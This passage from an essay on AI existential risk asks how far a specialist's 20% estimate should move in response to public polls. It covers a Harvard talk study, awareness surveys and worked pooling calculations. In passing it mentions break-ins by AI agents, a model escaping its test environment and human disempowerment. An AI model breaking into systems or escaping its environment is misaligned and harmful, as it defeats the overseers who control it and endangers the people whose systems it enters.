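Those specialists could point to the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, while AI risk specialists have no similar list of past disasters. But the comparison weakens the case for treating a broad elite ranking as a better guide than a public one. In 2018 the Forum's experts also thought the harmful effects of new technology, a category that combined AI with geoengineering and synthetic biology, were less likely and less severe than other risks, so they and the public placed AI about equally low. The Forum's respondents have since moved AI up to fifth over a ten-year horizon.

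Zhang and Dafoe suggest that AI ranked low in their survey either because most Americans did not see it as a great danger, or because they did but expected the danger to come after the ten years the question covered. In support of the second explanation, 12% of respondents thought the long-run impact of machines able to do most human work would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That is consistent with the later polls in which many people called extinction likely but did not base their vote on it.

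### One evening at Harvard

If voters rank AI low because they haven't heard the arguments, their estimates of the risk should rise when they do. The only study so far to measure this at a public event took place at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

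*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares) reports that about 180 people attended the event and 89 answered the same anonymous survey questions before and after it. The average probability they gave to extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
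|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The top row does not show that ignorance keeps the public calm, because the newcomers weren't calm before the talk. Their initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, and the typical audience member already thought a catastrophe about as likely as not. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so we don't know how far the same talk would move a voter who had no interest in it.

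The experts' row is weak evidence because it rests on two people who lowered their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate some of the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learned from human writing. Or the experts may have already heard the talk's arguments. Wright and colleagues describe a third possibility from research on the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used. In Delphi groups, people with more accurate opinions changed them less. But researchers could check the answers in those groups, which they can't do here.

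Several features of the evening probably raised the answers. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write the study. People answered the second survey a few minutes after hearing him, when some may have felt that a higher number was expected of them. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been less impressed. People also had to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded, which raises the answer for anyone who expects governments to step in. The answers came in seven bands, so moving up one band could add about ten to twenty points to a person's score.

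Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and they take this as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. That doesn't follow, because a good speaker can make people both more worried and more certain even when he is wrong. Confidence rose most among those who had heard little about the subject before, who were in the worst position to notice what the speaker had left out.

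### Awareness since 2022

The general public has also been hearing more about AI risk outside lectures. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, has asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts how many mention AI unprompted.

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
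| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

With about 300 people in each survey, each of the last two figures has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise in 2026. The level is much less reliable than the trend. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website for paid studies, whose users may well follow technology more closely than other Americans. The Observatory found that 24% of its participants named AI without prompting. Four months earlier, only 16% of YouGov's more representative sample had picked AI from a list, even though Elsey and Moss found that lists raise AI's share. The Observatory's sample was therefore probably unusually aware of AI. The Observatory also counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI.

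The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider 34% "a very meaningful number" on its own, since some participants evidently don't answer seriously. When it published its figure for December 2025, readers objected that someone could know about AI risk and still think three other dangers likelier. The author replied that there are few other serious candidates for causing extinction. The Observatory had also asked for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without showing any sign of having considered AI. The two measures usually moved together over time, which gives some reassurance about the trend.

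The author thinks that faster progress in AI and the summer's break-ins by AI agents caused this year's increase. If so, the public responds to signs of danger, at least dramatic ones, and its earlier lack of concern was a little more informative than the insensitivity argument implies. Even so, the 34% gives the specialist no reason to raise her estimate, since she read about the same incidents too.

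### Information, persuasion and a fair test

A change of mind is useful evidence about AI only if it would have been less likely had the facts been different. The Harvard audience would probably have shifted the same way if AI were harmless and Soares were mistaken but just as eloquent. A talk of the same length by an equally gifted sceptic would help show how much of the shift was due to persuasion. Sceptical forecasters barely changed their views after weeks of argument, and Field's short written warnings had no clear effect either.

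Deliberative polls come closer to what the specialist needs. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. In 2023, Stanford University and Meta ran one on how chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss the place of AI in society. Neither project was designed to measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

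A fair test of how information changes lay judgments of AI risk would start with a random sample of adults who agreed to take part, for pay, before they knew the subject. The organisers would randomly assign them to four groups. One would hear the case for concern, one the case against it and one both, while the fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. Each side would write its own material, and the other side could flag factual errors. The difference between the first two groups would show how far a one-sided presentation can push people in either direction. Comparing the group that heard both sides with the one that heard neither would show the effect of learning about the dispute.

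A fifth group could hear a skilled speaker warn about a risk that scientists know to be tiny, such as a large asteroid striking the Earth this century. If their estimates also rose by twelve points, the newcomers at Harvard may have been responding mostly to the speaker's delivery.

The groups would have to be much larger than the Harvard audience. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, each group would need roughly 270 people to give the organisers a good chance of detecting a six-point difference. The organisers should also question everyone again after three months, and someone other than the speakers should run the study and analyse the answers.

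The result would matter to the specialist because nobody in the sample would have chosen the subject. Lewis suggested imagining what reasonable people would conclude after studying a question, and the result would show her what such people did conclude. If randomly chosen adults heard both sides and typically settled on 3%, she would have a much better reason to lower her 20% than any election poll gives her. If they settled near 20%, critics could no longer attribute her field's estimates to the kind of people who join it.

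She still wouldn't know that the participants were right, since they would have no more experience of AI catastrophes than she has. The organisers could partly address this by asking every group to forecast events in AI over the following year, such as whether a company will report that a model has escaped its test environment. If the people who heard both sides made better forecasts than the people who heard neither, they learned something about AI and were not merely swayed.

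## How much to move: a worked calculation

To calculate how far the specialist should move from 20%, we need a probability for the public, but the election polls give only a ranking. We can try two values, 1% and 15%, which were roughly the most common answer and the median when Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

### Pooling two probabilities

In odds, the specialist's 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and a public credence of 1% is 1 to 99. Log-odds pooling takes the natural logarithms of these odds, averages them with a weight for each source, and turns the result back into a probability. If w is the weight on the public and the specialist's own estimate gets the rest, then

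new log-odds = (1 − w) × specialist's log-odds + w × public's log-odds

The specialist's log-odds are −1.386 and the public's are −4.595. With a weight of 0.1 on the public, the new log-odds are 0.9 × (−1.386) + 0.1 × (−4.595), which is −1.707. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.1814. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.1814/1.1814, which is 15.4%.

| Weight on the public | Result if the public's credence is 1% | Result if it is 15% |
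|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 0.25 | 10.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 17.4% |

The specialist's revised estimate depends more on what credence she infers from the ranking than on how much weight she gives it. If the public's credence is 15%, no weight can take her estimate below 15%, and weighting the public's view equally with her own lowers it by less than three points. If the public's credence is 1%, a weight of only 0.1 lowers her estimate by almost a quarter. She would therefore learn more by finding out what voters believe than by deciding how much weight their judgment deserves.

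The same formula works for better-informed groups. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. With equal weights, the pooled odds are 1 to 6, or 14.3%.

Averaging the logarithms makes sense because log-odds measure the strength of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed a 0.04% probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Another expert does the same for the second bed. A plain average of their probabilities gives the third bed about 50%, although together the experts have almost ruled out the other two. Log-odds pooling gives it about 95%.

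This sensitivity to low probabilities is a weakness when the people who give them know little. Many respondents who wrote 1% may have meant practically zero. With a weight of 0.1 on the public's estimate, the specialist would move to 15.4% if that estimate were 1%, but to 6.7% if it were one in a million. A plain average with the same weight gives about 18% in both cases. Most voters have probably never thought about the difference between 1% and one in a million, so that difference shouldn't cut the specialist's estimate by more than half.

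Log-odds pooling also has the advantage of giving the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Combining probability distributions* (2015) cites it as one reason for the method's popularity. Plain averages lack it. Suppose the specialist gives equal weight to a public credence of 1%, and a discovery doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe. Averaging before updating on the discovery gives 19.0%, and averaging after updating gives 17.7%.

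*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average with an example in which two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%. The plain average is 5.5%, while log-odds pooling gives 3.2%. The plain average is right if one of the two experts has the correct probability and we can't tell which. Our specialist would be in that position if she thought there was a 90% chance that her field's approach was sound and a 10% chance that she should adopt the public's 1%, and her weighted average would be 18.1%. Log-odds pooling fits better if she thinks both sides have weighed some of the evidence and both have made mistakes.

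### How many opinions a poll contains

The weight is only 0.1, even though the survey covers 2,000 people, because people who live in one country and follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they find that number by asking how many independent experts would leave the same error as the dependent group.

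Suppose each person's error has a variance (the average of its square) of 1. The average of n independent opinions then has an error variance of 1/n. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The equivalent number of independent opinions is one divided by that figure:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 2,000 respondents count as 2,000/400.8, or about five, independent respondents. Interviewing 100,000 people would still give about five, because the number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here. A hundred specialists with a correlation of 0.5 count as 100/50.5, or about two.

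Both correlations are guesses. The figure for specialists is higher because they read one another's work and many entered the field for similar reasons. With a correlation of 0.05 among voters, the survey would count as about 20 independent opinions, and with 0.5 it would count as two. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also warns that the combined result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

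If every opinion were equally good, five independent opinions from the public against two from specialists would give the public 71% of the weight. But opinions differ in quality, so the specialist can weight each one by one over its error variance. Suppose a voter's typical error, in log-odds, is three times a specialist's. The variance is then nine times as large, so the public's five opinions count as 0.56 of a specialist's. If the specialist's 20% sums up what her field thinks, it counts as two opinions, and the public's weight is 0.56/2.56, or 0.22. That moves her from 20% to 11.1% if the public's credence is 1%, and to 18.8% if it is 15%. If a voter's typical error were ten times a specialist's, the public's weight would fall to about 0.02 and the results would be 18.8% and 19.9%.

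To justify a weight of 0.5, she would have to believe that a voter's typical error is only about 1.6 times a specialist's. That isn't absurd for a danger with no record, where Wright and colleagues expect experts to do about as badly as everyone else. Her extra knowledge is a reason to choose a lower weight, but nobody can check how much lower it should be.

### When there is only a ranking

The likelihood-ratio method uses the ranking directly, so the specialist doesn't have to convert it into a probability. She asks how likely a low ranking would be if the risk were high and how likely it would be if the risk were low. Bayes' theorem then says

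new odds = old odds × (chance of a low ranking if the risk is high) / (chance of a low ranking if the risk is low)

Suppose a specialist thinks voters would rank AI low with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.9 if it were low. Her odds of 0.25 become 0.25 × 0.8/0.9, or 0.222, so her estimate falls from 20% to 18.2%.

| Chance of a low ranking if the risk is high | If the risk is low | The specialist's new estimate |
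|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 19.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.3% |

The 0.8 and 0.9 are guesses too, but they can be roughly checked against the poll by *The Argument*. About 93% of the voters who called extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues, and so did about 95% of the others. If this pattern held and every voter came to think extinction likely, the share listing AI would rise only from 6% to about 7%. Rounding makes these figures rough, but a change of wording can shift AI's share by far more than one point. So even if voters could judge the danger perfectly, their rankings would hardly reflect it.

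A ratio of 0.8 to 0.9 therefore seems to give the ranking too much weight. Accidents could also push AI up the list in a dangerous world, but the specialist already knows about those, so the two probabilities should be closer together for her. Her estimate would probably end up between 18.2% and 20%.

This version of the calculation makes one simplification that exaggerates the change. It treats her 20% as the chance that a catastrophe is coming and assumes that voters respond to whether one is coming, when at most they can notice signs that the risk is large.

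*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a similar case. Two people draw a coin from an urn that contains fair coins and coins biased two to one toward heads. Each may have evidence about which kind of coin it is, but neither knows how it will land. They should therefore combine their opinions about the kind of coin and then work out the chance of heads.

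Suppose the specialist thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 50% and a two-in-three chance that it is 5%, so her overall estimate is 20%. The low ranking cuts the odds that the risk is 50% from 0.5 to 0.444, which lowers the probability of that case from 33.3% to 30.8%. Her overall estimate falls to 0.308 × 50% + 0.692 × 5%, or 18.8%.

The likelihood-ratio method is right for an election ranking, because the ranking is a reaction and doesn't contain a probability. Pooling is right when a survey has asked people for a probability and there is reason to think they had one before they were asked.

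### When agreement strengthens a belief

Any average of two opinions lies between them, but Easwaran and colleagues argue that the right answer can sometimes be more extreme than either. They take an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer. Their rule, Upco, multiplies the odds. Odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 give odds of about 770 to 1, or 99.9%.

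Multiplying is right if each person has separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes two forecasters who want to know whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Both start at one half, and each moves to two-thirds after seeing a practice flip land heads. When they compare notes, two-thirds is still the right answer if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right answer is three-quarters.

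In practice, forecasters' information often partly overlaps. Averaging gives forecasters weights that add up to one, and full multiplication gives each of them a weight of one. The thesis cites work by Satopää and colleagues in which weights that added up to two did well on real forecasts.

The rule also depends on which credence counts as neutral, which Easwaran and colleagues call the break-even point. In their simplest version it is 50%, so any lower credence is evidence against the claim. Two specialists who each said 20% would have to drop to 5.9% after learning that they agreed, because each has odds of 1/4, and 1/4 × 1/4 gives odds of 1/16. That seems wrong for a catastrophe that few people would put at 50% before looking at the evidence.

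Easwaran and colleagues move the break-even point to 80% in an example where friends in Southern California wonder whether Saturday will be sunny. The friends all know that about 80% of days there are sunny, so one who says 80% adds no information, but one who says 90% must have seen a good forecast. For AI, the break-even point is the credence someone would hold before considering any evidence specific to AI.

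The next table divides another person's odds by the break-even odds, then multiplies the specialist's odds by that ratio. The independent colleague's ratio counts in full. The public's ratio is first raised to the power of 0.1, which is how Easwaran and colleagues represent a source that deserves less weight.

| Break-even point | An independent colleague says 20% | The public says 15% | The public says 1% |
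|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 54.3% | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| 1% | 86.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

The public's figures in the 20% row match log-odds pooling, the special case in which the specialist's own credence is the break-even point. Any credence lower than hers then counts as evidence against the danger. If the break-even point is instead 5%, a public credence of 15% is evidence for the danger and raises her estimate to 22.0%, even though the public is less worried than she is.

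Such an increase would be right only if voters had evidence of their own. For opinions about objective chances, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. Voters may know things about AI at work that a specialist doesn't, but they seem unlikely to know anything about loss of control that she hasn't already read. If she multiplies, she should probably give their 15% much less weight than 0.1.

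The jump to 54.3% is no more realistic. A colleague who attended the same seminars and read the same papers isn't independent. Easwaran and colleagues suggest a smaller exponent, or weight, in such cases. If five partly dependent people are worth three independent ones, for example, each gets a weight of 3/5. With a correlation of 0.5, two specialists count as 1.33 independent opinions. If the specialist gives her own view full weight, her colleague's agreement gets a weight of 0.33, which raises her estimate from 20% to about 30%. Even that is too much if her 20% already reflects years of talking to colleagues.

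### Errors that change the answer

The most common error is to count the same opinion twice. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people with credences of 80%, 60% and 60%. If the first multiplies her odds by theirs, she reaches 90%. But if the other two have already updated on each other's opinions in the same way, each will be at 69%, and multiplying by the odds for both new figures takes her to 95%. She has then counted their original opinions twice, because each new figure already includes both. Giving each new figure a weight of one half brings her back to 90%.

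A specialist makes this mistake when she averages her estimate with those of colleagues who have already adjusted theirs toward hers, or when she treats several polls of one electorate as separate evidence. If she multiplied her odds by 0.8/0.9 for each of the four surveys of American voters described earlier, her estimate would be 13.5%, compared with 18.2% after one. The four surveys asked different questions, but they recorded much the same reaction from the same voters in the same season.

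Public worry that echoes the specialists' own warnings causes a similar problem in the other direction. Some of the Americans who now think extinction likely are probably repeating what they heard in the news, so a specialist who treats their answers as independent support is counting her own field's opinion twice. If five yearly polls each put the public at 15%, and she multiplied in every one with a break-even point of 5% and a weight of 0.1, her estimate would rise from 20% to 31%, even if the respondents had only repeated the warnings and given her no new evidence. She can test for this by asking whether they would have been as worried if her field had said nothing.

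Another error is to lower an estimate when the public ranks AI low without being willing to raise it when the public ranks AI high. If a low ranking has a probability of 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.9 when the risk is low, a high ranking has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A high ranking would therefore double the specialist's odds and raise her estimate from 20% to 33.3%. A low ranking would reduce it only to 18.2%, a much smaller change, because she already expects a low ranking.

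The two changes balance exactly. Before she sees the poll, the probability of a low ranking is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.88. Her average estimate afterwards is 0.88 × 18.2% + 0.12 × 33.3%, which is 20%. If she moved down after a low ranking but ignored a high one, her average would be 18.4%. She could then predict, before knowing the result, that the poll would lower her estimate on average, so the change couldn't be a response to evidence.

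Salience has risen in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. Someone who cited the low 2022 figure as a reason for calm has to treat this year's higher figure as a reason for concern, unless she can explain the rise by something that would have happened even if AI were safe, or by events her estimate already accounts for.

### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where the value comes from | Effect of another value |
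|---|---|---|
| Public credence of 1% or 15% | Survey answers about extinction, some of them made up on the spot | At a weight of 0.1, 15.4% or 19.4% |
| Weight of 0.1 on the public | Guess | A weight of 0.5 gives 4.8% or 17.4% |
| Chances of a low ranking, 0.8 and 0.9 | Guesses | With 0.5 in place of 0.8, 12.2% |
| Correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 | Guesses | With 0.05 among voters, a poll counts as 20 opinions instead of five |
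| Break-even point | Guess | For a public credence of 15%, 17.4% if it is 50% and 22.0% if it is 5% |

Both survey figures also cover only extinction, and only this century, so they describe a narrower event than the specialist's 20%.

Her own 20% is as uncertain as anything in the table. In the selection model, a field with an average credence of 20% can come from a population whose average is about 5%. If she attributed half of that gap, in log-odds, to selection, she would start at 10.3% instead. Giving the public's credence a weight of 0.1 would then move her to 8.3% if that credence is 1%, or to 10.7% if it is 15%. The correction for selection changes her estimate by almost ten points, while the public's credence changes it by two at most.
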